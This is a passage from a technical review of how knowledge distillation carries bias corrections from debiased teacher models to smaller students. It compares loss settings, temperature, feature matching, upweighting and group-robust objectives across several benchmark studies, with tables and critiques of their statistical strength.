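1. Train two large teachers of the same architecture, one ordinarily and one with adversarial removal.
2. Distil each into smaller students using soft labels alone, with no debiasing of the student. Start some students from random weights and others from a pretrained model.
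3. Train an ordinary small model and a directly debiased one for comparison.
4. Freeze every model and train several new nonlinear attackers on its last-layer features. Use tweets that played no part in training the models, balanced so that an attacker can't exploit a correlation between race and the task label.
5. Report the most successful attacker's accuracy for each model, alongside its worst-group accuracy and parity gap, over several seeds.

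Measuring how much of the debiasing carries over to a student requires a control, the student of the ordinary teacher. Suppose attackers score 70% on the ordinary teacher and 55% on the debiased one, but 68% on the ordinary teacher's student and 66% on the debiased teacher's student. Debiasing lowered leakage by 15 points in the teacher and only 2 in the student, so about 13% of the reduction carried over to the student. With 10,000 test tweets, each score has a margin of error of about 1 point either way, so a 2-point difference would need several seeds to confirm.

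The argument from the loss predicts roughly this pattern for pretrained students, and it predicts that much more of the improvement in the parity gap would survive. If leakage fell nearly as much in the students as in the teachers, soft labels would be shaping the students' features far more than the loss requires. If it fell only in students that started from random weights, the leakage would come mainly from pretraining, and changing the student's initial weights might help more than improving the teacher.

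## Choosing what the student copies and on which data

After training the teacher, a developer must still choose how much weight to give the true labels, what temperature to use, whether to match the teacher's features, and which inputs to distil on. Lee and Lee varied only how they distilled a group DRO teacher on Waterbirds, and their students' worst-group accuracies ranged from 67.9% to 87.5%.

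### The share of true labels

Most of that range comes from α, the weight on the soft labels. The table compares students trained with equal weight on the true and soft labels (α = 0.5) with students trained without true labels (α = 1).

| | Worst group, α = 0.5 | Worst group, α = 1 | Average, α = 0.5 | Average, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.9% | 84.9% | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| CelebA | 62.0% | 84.4% | 95.6% | 93.7% |
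| CivilComments | 69.1% | 74.0% | 87.5% | 85.0% |

On CelebA, dropping the true labels raised retention from 38% to 86%. The CivilComments gain is less certain, because the α = 0.5 scores there have a standard deviation of 6.5 points over three runs. Average accuracy fell on both datasets, so a developer who chose α by average accuracy would pick the more biased student.

The true labels do harm even though they are correct, partly because they give every waterbird the same target, and the background predicts that target in 95% of the training images. Soft labels vary more, since a teacher might give a clearly visible waterbird a probability of 0.95 and a half-hidden one 0.70. If both birds are on water, the background can't account for the difference, so the student has to use features of the bird to match it.

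The other reason is that the loss on a true label keeps falling as the student becomes more confident, so the student can keep lowering it by using the background as extra evidence. With a soft label, the loss stops falling once the student matches the label's probabilities.

The size of this effect depends on the τ² factor. Suppose the teacher's logits favour the right class by t = 2, a probability of 0.88, and the student can freely choose its own margin m for that image. At α = 0.5, the loss is lowest where

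1 − σ(m) = k · (σ(m/τ) − σ(t/τ))

Here σ is the logistic function, and k is τ if the loss includes the τ² factor and 1/τ if it doesn't. At τ = 4, the student's best probability is 0.91 with the factor and 0.98 without it. Lee and Lee's published formula doesn't include the τ² factor. If their code also leaves it out, their α = 0.5 students learned mostly from the true labels, and a loss with the factor might do less harm at the same α. They tested no α between 0.5 and 1.

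Other evidence favours a high α. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou cite a 2022 study by Chai, Jang and Wang which found that raising α made students fairer. But true labels are useful where the teacher is wrong. Lukasik and colleagues found that varying the mix of true and soft labels by class gave better accuracy on the worst class than a fixed mix. So α = 1 is a sensible default when the teacher is accurate on every group. When it isn't, the developer could try giving the true labels some weight in the classes where the teacher is weak.

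### Temperature

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) ran the most thorough study of temperature and fairness. They distilled ordinarily trained teachers at α = 0.8 and temperatures up to 10, with some runs at 20, 30 and 40. They trained five teachers and five students for each setting.

They first asked whether distillation changes some classes more than others. For each class, they divided the model's accuracy on that class by its overall accuracy, then used Welch's t-test to compare this ratio between two sets of five models. The table shows how many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes differed significantly when they distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18.

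| Temperature | Student compared with the same network trained without a teacher | Student compared with its teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 | 314 |
| 5 | 190 | 218 |
| 10 | 408 | 86 |
| 20 | 427 | 77 |
| 40 | 223 | 238 |

The paper's headline figure of 41% comes from the 408 classes at τ = 10. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about 50 classes would pass by chance, so the 77 at τ = 2 are weak evidence of any effect, but the 408 are strong evidence. A significant difference can be an improvement or a loss. Up to τ = 20, raising the temperature also made the student's strengths and weaknesses across classes more like its teacher's. This pattern is more useful for debiasing because it should help a debiased teacher's correction transfer to the student.

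They then measured fairness in two image tasks. In CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, and the groups were young and older people. In Trifeature, a set of artificial images in which every shape appears equally often in every colour, the task was to recognise the shape, and the groups were the colours. All figures below are in percentage points, and lower is fairer.

| | Equalised odds difference, CelebA | Demographic parity difference, CelebA | Equalised odds difference, Trifeature |
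|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4.69 | 9.41 | 0.00 |
| Small model without a teacher | 6.11 | 10.60 | 2.81 |
| Student, τ = 1 | 6.02 | 9.97 | 1.67 |
| Student, τ = 4 | 5.36 | 9.38 | 1.32 |
| Student, τ = 10 | 4.98 | 8.86 | 1.01 |
| Student, τ = 20 | 5.12 | 9.28 | 1.06 |
| Student, τ = 40 | 6.05 | 10.12 | 1.85 |

Fairness improved up to τ = 10, fell slightly at 20 and was nearly back to the small model's level on CelebA by 40. The gains were larger on HateXplain, a set of social media posts labelled for hate speech. There the equalised odds difference for race was 6.41 points without a teacher, 6.18 at τ = 1 and 2.99 at τ = 9.

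The improvement may be partly because the teachers were fairer than the small models, and higher temperatures made students more like their teachers. This can't fully explain it, because some students ended up slightly fairer than their teachers.

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou attribute the reversal at very high temperatures to soft labels that are almost uniform. The loss may also contribute, because their formula has no τ² factor. Without that factor, the soft-label gradient at τ = 40 is about 1,600 times weaker, and the student would learn almost entirely from the true labels. But the missing factor would already have weakened the teacher's influence at τ = 10, where that influence seems to have been strong.

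The reported CelebA results also vary surprisingly little, with standard deviations between 0.01 and 0.11 points over five runs. If the test set has the same age mix as the training set, it contains about 2,200 older people who smile and as many who don't, so one photograph changes a rate by about 0.05 points. Ganesh and colleagues found that fairness usually varies far more between seeds than these results do.

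No published study seems to have varied the temperature with a debiased teacher. Lee and Lee used τ = 4 throughout, as did Kenfack and colleagues. A developer could reasonably try a few values between 2 and 10 and compare worst-group accuracy on validation data.

### Copying features and the last layer

Lee and Lee's own method, DeTT (debiasing by teacher transplanting), matches the teacher's features instead of its outputs. It has four steps.

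1. As in JTT, collect the training examples that an ordinarily trained network gets wrong.
2. Copy the teacher's last layer into the student and freeze it.
3. If the student's features are narrower than the teacher's, add a projector, a few small layers that widen them to fit.
4. Train the rest of the student to match the teacher's features, counting each example from step 1 up to 50 times.

Written as a loss, the last step minimises the average of

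w(x) · ‖Π(φ_S(x)) − φ_T(x)‖²

where φ_S and φ_T are the student's and teacher's features, Π is the projector, and w(x) is the upweighting factor for the examples from step 1 and 1 for the rest. The true labels serve only to find the examples to upweight. Because student and teacher share a last layer, a student that matched the features exactly would also match the outputs.

Lee and Lee tested the parts of the method separately. The table gives worst-group accuracies with the group DRO teacher.

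| What the student matches | Upweighting | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | No | 84.9% | 84.4% |
| Outputs | Yes | 86.3% | 89.1% |
| Features, with the teacher's last layer | No | 71.4% | 89.0% |
| Features, with the teacher's last layer | Yes (DeTT) | 87.5% | 89.5% |

On Waterbirds, copying features without upweighting did 13.5 points worse than plain output matching. The student lost accuracy mainly on birds with mismatched backgrounds. It scored 19 points below the teacher on waterbirds on land and 6 points below on landbirds on water, but slightly above the teacher on landbirds on land. Lee and Lee suggest that birds with mismatched backgrounds are too rare in the training data for the student to learn their features accurately.

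The feature loss may make this worse because it gives the same weight to every feature, including those the last layer ignores. Suppose one of the teacher's features encodes the bird and another the background, and the last layer gives the background feature a weight of zero. Equal errors in the two features add the same amount to the loss, but only the error in the bird feature changes the prediction. A small student may therefore use capacity to reproduce the background. This can't be a general rule, because feature copying did better than output matching on CelebA.

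Lee and Lee conclude that both the copied last layer and the upweighting are essential, but their results support this only for students that match features. A student that matched outputs with upweighting came within 1.2 points of DeTT on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA. Both differences are within the variation between runs, and the one on CelebA corresponds to less than one photograph of a blond man. Output matching with upweighting is also simpler, since it needs no projector. Lee and Lee added one to their output-matching students to keep all the models the same size, but the students trained without upweighting did about as well without the projector.

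On the language tasks, DeTT scored 75.0% on CivilComments, compared with 74.0% for output matching and 77.3% for a small model trained directly with group DRO. On MultiNLI, it raised worst-group accuracy from 51.0% to 70.2%. Average accuracy also rose, from 57.3% to 74.8%, so much of the worst-group gain probably came from learning the task better. With the JTT teacher on Waterbirds, DeTT's student scored 77.0%, below the 80.5% from applying JTT directly to the small network.

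### Which features to match

Feature matching often does no better than output matching. *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared plain distillation with 15 more complex distillation methods on five image datasets whose test images differ systematically from the training images. None of the 15 had a higher average accuracy. The choice of layer also mattered. On a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, plain distillation scored 81.1%. Adding feature matching at one of the first three groups of layers lowered the score to between 71.7% and 75.7%, while adding it at the last group raised the score to 82.1%.

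Zhang and colleagues also distilled a teacher trained with invariant risk minimisation, which aims to find features that predict the label equally well in different settings. On digits with a misleading colour, this teacher's student scored 11.4%, compared with 10.3% for an ordinary teacher's student. They take this as a sign that distillation can't pass on much robustness. But the teacher itself scored only 26.6% on this two-class task, where guessing would score about 50%, so it had hardly any robustness to pass on.

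SubDistill selects the features to match. At each of several layers, it measures how strongly each of the teacher's activations affects the outputs for the task, then finds the small set of directions that matters most. The student learns to match the teacher in those directions by minimising

‖V(a_S − μ_S) − Uᵀ(a_T − μ_T)‖²

alongside the usual output loss. Here a_S and a_T are the student's and teacher's activations, μ_S and μ_T are their means, U holds the selected directions and V rotates the student's activations to line up with them.

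Chormai and colleagues compared SubDistill with output matching and three other feature-matching methods in their February 2026 test on wading birds. Digits in the images identified the bird in the transfer set but were random in the test set. The table gives test accuracy when none of the images had digits and when all of them did.

| Teacher and student | Outputs only, no digits | Outputs only, all digits | Best of three other methods, all digits | SubDistill, no digits | SubDistill, all digits |
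|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to a smaller ResNet-18 | 90.8% | 45.6% | 61.6% | 93.6% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet-101 to MobileNetV4 | 90.0% | 32.0% | 30.7% | 96.8% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 to EfficientFormerV2 | 91.9% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 96.4% | 58.3% |

For the last two pairs, the other feature-matching methods did little or no better than output matching. SubDistill's advantage therefore seems to come from which features it matches or how it aligns them, not from feature matching itself.

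These teachers were not debiased, so the results don't show how SubDistill would copy a correction. It might suit a teacher with a retrained last layer. Directions that the new layer ignores would have little effect on the outputs, so SubDistill would tend to leave them out. Tuning on validation images with random digits helped all the methods, but it may have helped the feature-matching ones more because they had an extra setting to tune, the weight on the feature loss.

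A student can also learn to match the teacher's explanation heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. *Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) adds to the output-matching loss a penalty for differences between the two models' heatmaps. In one experiment, the teacher had learned to focus on the bird, and the transfer set was a version of Waterbirds with a stronger link between bird and background than the original. On test images with that link reversed, students that also matched heatmaps were significantly more accurate than those that matched only outputs. This experiment is closer to distilling a debiased teacher than Chormai and colleagues' test is.

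Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, trained students on the teacher's heatmaps alone. These students reached 98.2% accuracy on coloured digits whose colours no longer matched the training pattern, compared with 92.1% for students trained to match the teacher's deep features. They point out that reweighting can't help when every training example contains the shortcut, because there are no counterexamples to upweight. A heatmap can still show the student that the teacher did not rely on the colour.

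### Upweighting and validation data

The developer can also change the transfer set, most simply by upweighting. Lee and Lee varied DeTT's upweighting factor, which affected worst-group accuracy as follows.

| Upweighting factor | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No upweighting | 71.4% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 76.6% | 88.0% |
| 20 | 84.7% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 89.5% |

On Waterbirds, the factor made a 16-point difference, and the best value was the largest one tested, so a higher one might do better. On CelebA, the difference was 1.5 points, or about three photographs of blond men. Since the best factor depends on the dataset, Lee and Lee chose it using validation images with group labels. DeTT therefore needs some group labels for tuning, though none for training.

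A developer with group labels for the whole transfer set can weight the distillation loss by group, as *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) did. Its students had higher worst-group accuracy than the same network trained from scratch with a group-robust method.

A developer without group labels can use fixed settings. Kenfack and colleagues did no tuning or model selection during distillation, and their students still kept most of the retrained teachers' gain on Waterbirds and CelebA.

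### Unrelated images

If the original images carry the spurious correlation, the developer can distil on different ones. Lee and Lee trained DeTT students on ImageNet photographs, without labels, upweighting or group-labelled validation data. Worst-group accuracy was 82.1% on Waterbirds and 80.6% on CelebA. The Waterbirds result is slightly higher than the 81.1% from training the small network directly with group DRO and full group labels. The CelebA result is lower than the 84.4% from matching outputs on the original faces.

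The accuracies for each group show that the students failed in different ways.

| Group | Teacher | Student distilled on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 93.4% | 85.0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 90.8% | 82.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| Landbirds on land | 91.7% | 91.1% |
| Blond women | 92.1% | 90.1% |
| Blond men | 90.7% | 80.6% |
| Non-blond women | 93.8% | 92.6% |
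| Non-blond men | 93.8% | 93.2% |

The Waterbirds student lost 8 to 9 points on waterbirds whatever the background, and almost nothing on landbirds, so it became worse at recognising waterbirds but hardly more reliant on the background. Moving the cut-off between the two classes might recover part of the loss. The CelebA student lost 10 points on blond men but only 2 on blond women, so a single cut-off wouldn't fix it. ImageNet contains many photographs of birds but has no classes for hair colour, which may be why ImageNet worked better for Waterbirds.

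### Missing groups and generated images

Dropping the true labels doesn't help much when the transfer set lacks a group. In *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025) distilled CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, into a tiny vision transformer using soft labels alone. The transfer set contained only young blond women and older men who weren't blond for a gender classification task, and only birds on matching backgrounds for a bird task. Worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9% for the teacher to 53.4% for the student on faces, and from 93.8% to 13.0% on birds. Of the test images on which student and teacher disagreed, 96% of the faces and 94% of the birds came from the missing groups.

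Their remedy, ConfiG, uses an image generator to fill the gaps.

1. Distil a first student on the real images, so that it picks up the shortcut.
2. Take a real image and edit it towards a different class, for example from a woman to a man.
3. Adjust the result until the teacher is confident of the new class and the first student is not.
4. Train a new student on a mixture of real and generated images.

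Step 3 minimises

f(x)² + (1 − t(x))²

where f(x) and t(x) are the probabilities that the first student and the teacher give the new class. An image of a young blond man would score well if the first student takes blond hair as a sign of a woman. The developer doesn't need to know in advance what the shortcut is.

| Training images | Worst group, faces | Worst group, birds |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 53.4% | 13.0% |
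| Real images, with stronger cropping and blending | 74.4% | 37.2% |
| Real and edited images, without step 3 | 87.0% | 33.2% |
| Full ConfiG | 88.2% | 39.5% |
| Full ConfiG, with stronger cropping and blending | 90.0% | 51.6% |

Blending pairs of real images takes far less computation than generating new ones, and on birds it gave most of the improvement. On faces, nearly all of ConfiG's benefit came from editing images towards the other class. Even the best student in the table was 42 points behind its teacher on birds, so having some real examples of every group is much better. The method also relies on the teacher to judge the generated images, and results were worse with a weaker teacher.

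CLIP's robustness comes from broad training data rather than a debiasing method, so ConfiG's effect with a debiased teacher is unknown. No published experiment keeps a debiased teacher fixed and varies only the share of minority examples in a transfer set of constant size. Lee and Lee's upweighting results come closest. On Waterbirds, the gains are large at first and smaller later, as the least-squares calculation predicts. But upweighting repeats the same few images, so these results can't show what new minority examples would add.

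## Debiasing the student while it is distilled

A developer can also put a fairness objective into the student's loss instead of relying on the teacher's correction. The student may then be fair even if the teacher is not. Cheng and colleagues debiased the teacher and student together, so their benchmark can't show which of the two needs debiasing.

### Ordinary and robust objectives

Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, varied the two separately. Their groups are classes, such as cats or trucks, and not demographic groups. They trained teachers and students with three objectives, which makes nine pairings:

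- the ordinary objective, the average loss over all examples
- the balanced objective, the average of the per-class losses, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one
- the robust objective, the highest per-class loss.

When all classes are equally common, the first two are the same.

The student trains without true labels. Its loss on class y is

φ_y = Σᵢ p_y(xᵢ) · ℓ(y, xᵢ) / Σᵢ p_y(xᵢ)

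where p_y(xᵢ) is the teacher's probability that image i belongs to class y, and ℓ(y, xᵢ) is the student's cross-entropy loss if y is the right answer. An image that the teacher considers 70% cat and 30% dog counts towards both classes in that ratio. This doesn't carry over to groups such as blond men, because a teacher that predicts hair colour gives no probability that the person is a man. The developer would need attribute labels or a second model to predict them.

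Training the robust student alternates two steps, much as group DRO does:

1. Compute the student's loss on each class, multiply that class's weight λ_y by exp(γ · loss), with γ = 0.1, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
2. Take a few gradient steps on the student with the new weights.

Step 1 uses held-out validation images, because a network that fits its training images perfectly has no worst class on them. The validation labels can be the true ones or the teacher's. In step 2, the weights act as margins. Class y has weight c_y, which is λ_y divided by the teacher's average probability for y, and the loss trains the student to favour y over class j by an extra log(c_y/c_j). Multiplying the loss by a weight would have no effect once the loss reached zero, whereas a margin still changes what the student has to output.

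The table gives worst-class accuracy after distilling a ResNet-56 into a ResNet-32. The robust students used the teacher's validation labels.

| Teacher | Student | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, rare classes | CIFAR-100, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 86.4% | 41.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 89.6% | 45.7% | 72.4% | 8.0% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 89.6% | 38.9% | 64.1% | 10.2% |
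| Balanced | Robust | | | 73.5% | 13.4% |
| Robust | Robust | 83.8% | 19.2% | 69.9% | 11.3% |

The second row shows plain distillation from a debiased teacher, which passes most of the improvement on to the student. On CIFAR-10 with rare classes, robust training raised the teacher's worst-class accuracy from 57.3% to 74.8%, and the plainly distilled student's rose from 57.2% to 72.4%. This is an easier case than Waterbirds because a correction that favours weak classes shows directly in the soft labels, and these datasets have no planted shortcut for the student to use instead.

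Robust students can also have much lower average accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the robust student of an ordinary teacher averaged 62.3%, while the ordinary student of a robust teacher averaged 71.4% and also did better on the worst class. To reduce this trade-off, Wang and colleagues mixed the balanced and robust objectives. On the datasets with rare classes, some of the resulting ResNet-32 students had better combinations of average and worst-class accuracy than the larger teachers.

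When teacher and student were the same size, the best pairing beat a robust network trained without a teacher by 0.8 to 2.9 points across five datasets. This lead is somewhat overstated because it comes from picking the best of several pairings on the test set. Wang and colleagues did not train a robust ResNet-32 without a teacher, so the same comparison can't be made for the smaller students.

The CIFAR-100 scores are also noisy. Half of the test set was used for validation, leaving about 50 test images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by about 2 points. Most students of a given teacher type also shared a single teacher. In the same-size experiment on CIFAR-10 with rare classes, ordinary students scored 36.7% when they shared one ordinary teacher and 60.1% when each had a different teacher.

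### Why the most robust teacher need not be the best

The last row of the table is the surprising one. Making both models robust gave the worst result on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues' theory offers an explanation. The robust student wants to minimise its true worst-class loss but can only measure the version computed from the teacher's probabilities. They prove that the two differ by at most

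B · max over y of E|p_y(x)/π̃_y − η_y(x)/π_y| + estimation error

Here B is the largest possible loss, η_y(x) is the true probability of class y given the image, π_y is the true frequency of the class, and π̃_y is the teacher's average probability for it. The teacher's worst-class accuracy doesn't appear in the bound. A good teacher for training a robust student has accurate probabilities within each class, up to a constant factor. The estimation error also tends to be smaller when the teacher's predictions make the student's loss vary less between examples.

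Ordinary cross-entropy training moves a model's predictions towards the true probabilities, while robust training deliberately shifts them towards weak classes. In an invented set of 1,000 images, 900 show an animal that looks like a cat, though 1% of these are really dogs, and the other 100 are ambiguous, half of them dogs. An accurate teacher gives "dog" a probability of 0.01 on the first kind and 0.50 on the second. The 900 cat-like images then supply 9 of the 59 units of dog probability, so they make up 15% of the student's dog loss. A robust teacher that multiplies the odds of "dog" by ten gives 0.09 and 0.91, which raises that share to 48%, so a robust student of this teacher would get almost half of its training signal for "dog" from images that nearly all show cats.

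An ordinary student has no correction of its own, so it benefits from a teacher that supplies one. This suggests applying the robust objective once, to either the teacher or the student. The rule is less clear when some classes are rare, since an ordinary teacher may have learned them too poorly to give accurate probabilities. In that setting, balanced teachers produced better robust students than ordinary teachers did. Using true validation labels also made a robust teacher much less harmful to a robust student, raising the CIFAR-100 score from 19.2% to 41.2%.

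Even for ordinary students, a teacher's worst-class accuracy is a poor predictor of the student's. Wang and colleagues measured average accuracy on the 50 worst ImageNet classes. The robust ResNet-34 teacher scored 27.9%, slightly below the ordinary teacher's 28.1%, but its ordinary ResNet-18 student scored 23.9%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary teacher's student.

### Reweighting groups by their distillation loss

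GroupDistil, the method in *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation*, works with any labelled groups. It keeps group DRO's updates but replaces the classification loss with the distillation loss:

L = Σ_g w_g · L_g

L_g is the distillation loss on group g, and the weight w_g grows when that loss is high. The Waterbirds experiment used τ = 4, α = 0.9 and a ResNet-50 teacher trained with group DRO.

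| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.9% | 86.8% |
| ResNet-18, group DRO, no teacher | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-18, plain distillation | 95.2% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-18, GroupDistil | 86.6% | 81.7% |

GroupDistil scored 3.7 points higher than plain distillation on the worst group but 8.6 points lower on the average. The average weights groups by their share of the training data, so a developer who expects similar proportions in use would see the full 8.6-point loss. Its 2-point lead over the directly debiased network is small enough to be due to chance.

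The weights depend mainly on how much the student disagrees with the teacher. If the teacher is wrong about a group and the student copies its mistakes, the soft-label loss for that group is low and the group gets little extra weight. Only the true-label term, which has a coefficient of 0.1, raises the group's weight in this case. The method therefore suits a teacher that is accurate on every group.

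The heart-scan results add little evidence. The task was to tell patients with a thickened heart muscle from healthy people, and the groups were defined by make of scanner. Training included only four patients from the rare scanner.

| Model | First rare scanner | Second rare scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 53.3% | 62.2% |
| Student's network, group DRO, no teacher | 46.7% | 56.2% |
| Plain distillation | 55.8% | 64.2% |
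| GroupDistil | 62.8% | 66.5% |

The test sets contained 6 patients for the first scanner and 16 for the second, with 20 frames from each. Guessing would score 50%, so the teachers had almost no ability on these scanners to transfer to the students.

Some later methods change other parts of the procedure. *FERD* (2025) concerns adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand small image changes designed to cause errors. It finds that students are strong and weak on the same classes as their teachers, even when the transfer set has equal numbers of each class, and proposes sampling the weak classes more often. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) adjusts how soft the teacher's labels are for each class. *PAFO* (2026), a method for models that predict users' preferences, gives each group its own teacher and starts the student from the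 weights of a minority group's teacher.

### Matching features across groups

Jung, Lee and colleagues, in *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition* (2021), start from an ordinary, biased teacher. They want the student to copy the features that help with every group and to leave out those that differ between groups. The loss is

L = CE(true label, student) + (λ/2) · Σ_y Σ_a D²(T_y, S_a,y)

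T_y is the distribution of the teacher's features for class y across all groups, and S_a,y is the student's for class y and group a. D is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. With samples u from the first and v from the second,

D² = mean of k(u, u′) + mean of k(v, v′) − 2 · mean of k(u, v)

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel k is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the teacher's features were all at one point and the student's were all at one point, D² would be 0 if the two points coincided, 0.79 if they were σ apart and nearly 2 if they were far apart.

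Within a class, every group has the same target, so the penalty also pulls the groups' features towards each other. With two groups, the D² between them is at most twice the sum of each group's D² from the target. If the penalty reaches zero, the groups' features within each class have the same distribution, and the student satisfies equalised odds. Each training batch contains equal numbers of examples from every combination of class and group, so the method needs group labels for all the training data.

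Each cell below gives accuracy, then the largest accuracy gap between groups within any class, in percentage points. In the skewed CIFAR-10, the groups are colour and greyscale images. The UTKFace task is to classify faces into three age bands, and the groups are four races. The CelebA task is to predict whether annotators called a face attractive, and the groups are men and women.

| Model | Skewed CIFAR-10 | UTKFace | CelebA |
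|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher | 79.6%, 31.3 | 74.5%, 39.3 | 78.3%, 21.8 |
| Plain distillation | 80.3%, 34.1 | 76.2%, 41.3 | 78.6%, 22.5 |
| Fair feature distillation | 82.8%, 6.1 | 74.7%, 28.5 | 80.2%, 5.9 |
| Similar penalty, no teacher | 82.5%, 6.2 | 72.4%, 35.0 | 79.8%, 3.0 |

The method clearly works, but the last row shows that the teacher contributes little on two of the three datasets. On CelebA, the version without a teacher was fairer. The teacher noticeably improved both measures only on UTKFace. Teacher and student had the same architecture, so these results don't show what a larger teacher would add or how much a smaller student would lose.

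An ordinary teacher's soft labels can also undo part of a correction to the student. On the skewed CIFAR-10, balanced batches alone cut the gap from 31.3 to 7.1 points. Adding the biased teacher's soft labels raised it to 20.4.

Jung, Lee and colleagues also tried an unbiased teacher, trained on every image in both colour and greyscale. A student that copied this teacher's features on the skewed transfer set still had a large gap. The gap was smallest when the student copied the average of the teacher's features for the colour and greyscale versions of each image.

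### Teachers that ignore the protected attribute

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, use the same averaging on faces. They take a photograph x and use an image editor to make a version x′ in which the person appears to be of the other sex. The student S then learns to match the average of the teacher's representations of the two, by minimising

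‖S(x) − m‖² + ‖S(x′) − m‖², where m = (T(x) + T(x′)) / 2

They usually add a penalty on the difference between S(x) and S(x′). The table shows results for predicting blond hair on CelebA.

| Training | Answers changed by editing sex | Answers changed by editing hair length | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47.1 points |
| Penalty for reacting to the edit, no teacher | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51.0 points |
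| Distillation with averaging | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13.2 points |

The second model barely uses a person's apparent sex, yet it treats men and women less evenly than the ordinary model does. It relies more on hair length, which correlates with sex but which the editor is meant to leave unchanged. The distilled student relies less on both but is 2.4 points less accurate. The first column is based on 230 edited photographs, so the difference between 2.5% and 4.4% is about four photographs.

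They then compared four teachers on an artificial dataset. One kind of image distortion was the protected attribute, and another, correlated with it, stood in for hair length.

| Teacher | Teacher's answers changed by the correlated attribute | Student's equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to ignore the protected attribute | 41.5% | 12.7 points |
| Ordinary | 21.4% | 7.3 points |
| Distilled with averaging | 11.7% | 4.9 points |
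| Trained on data without the correlation | 10.8% | 4.0 points |

The less a teacher relied on the correlated attribute, the fairer its student was. Reliance on the protected attribute itself was misleading, since the teacher trained to ignore it produced the least fair student. Four teachers on one artificial dataset can't establish a general rule, and the experiments again did not involve compression. Still, the result suggests that a teacher may switch to a proxy that adversarial removal didn't reach. Before distilling such a teacher, a developer can test for this by editing the likely proxies and counting how many of its answers change.

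### Learning from the teacher's estimate of the error

*Residual-as-Teacher* (March 2026) changes the teacher's task to predicting the student's errors. In each round, the teacher trains on those errors on labelled data, then estimates them on the transfer set. The student is then updated to reduce the estimated errors, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the right answer is 10 and the teacher always predicts half of whatever value it is trained on. A student that copies the teacher learns 5. In the new method, the teacher repeatedly estimates the student's remaining error, and the student adds each estimate to its prediction. A student that starts at 0 has an error of 10, which the teacher estimates as 5, so the student moves to 5. The next estimate is 2.5, which moves the student to 7.5, then 8.75, and so on toward 10. The paper proves that, for a class of kernel methods, the student's error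 can shrink at the best possible rate as data grow, while the error of a student that copies the teacher stays constant.

"Bias" here means a systematic error in estimation. The method could help with group bias when the two overlap, for example when a teacher consistently underestimates how likely blond men are to be blond. But the theory bounds average error, which can be low even when the error on a small group is high. The teacher must also be able to detect the errors on that group. If it treats blond men like other men, it may estimate the error on them as zero, and the student will never correct that error.

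The method could even undo a bias correction. If a teacher approves equal shares of two groups that have different rates of positive labels, some of those approvals count as errors against the labels, and training on the residuals would push the student back towards the labels. The method also requires retraining the teacher repeatedly, so a team that has only a finished teacher cannot use it. The experiments use synthetic data and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A test on Waterbirds or CelebA would show whether the method helps small groups.

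### Choosing by the group labels available

When all the training data has group labels, a good first step is to debias the small network directly, for instance with group DRO. This network is the baseline for any distilled student, since Lee and Lee found that direct debiasing usually did better than plain distillation, and Cheng and colleagues concluded that a model already being debiased gains nothing from a teacher. If a debiased teacher is clearly more accurate than the baseline on the worst group, it is worth distilling as well, mostly on soft labels and with extra weight on the groups that the student imitates badly. The distilled student is worth keeping only if its worst-group accuracy beats the baseline's by more than the margin of error and its average accuracy is acceptable.

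With only a few group labels, a practitioner can set some aside for the final test and divide the rest between refitting last layers and choosing settings. One candidate model is an ordinary small network with its last layer refitted on balanced examples. Kenfack and colleagues found that this beat plain distillation from an average of debiased teachers on all three of their datasets. The other candidate is a student distilled on soft labels alone, with extra weight on the examples that an ordinary network gets wrong. Refitting the distilled student's last layer is also worth trying because it takes little compute.

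A debiased teacher is most valuable **when there are no group labels**, because it may pass on the benefit of labels that someone else collected. The student should be trained on the teacher's soft labels alone, at a fixed temperature such as 4. With several teachers, Kenfack and colleagues' weighting can favour those that disagree with a deliberately biased model. With one teacher, the method of Tiwari and colleagues can give more weight to examples that the student's early layers get confidently wrong. But nobody can check whether any of this worked without group labels, so labelling some examples should come first. A small set can be enough for tuning, as it was for JTT, but a test set needs more. Each protected attribute needs its own labels, because distillation can affect different attributes differently, as it did in Dey and Kumar's audit.

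Debiasing the small model without a teacher is better when the developer has group labels and the only available teacher is biased, because the teacher's soft labels can bring the bias back. It is also better when the teacher's worst-group accuracy is no higher than the small network can reach by itself, as with Lee and Lee's JTT teacher on CelebA. A teacher is worth using when it was trained with group labels that the developer lacks, or when debiasing the small network directly works poorly.

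## Debiasing and distillation in language models

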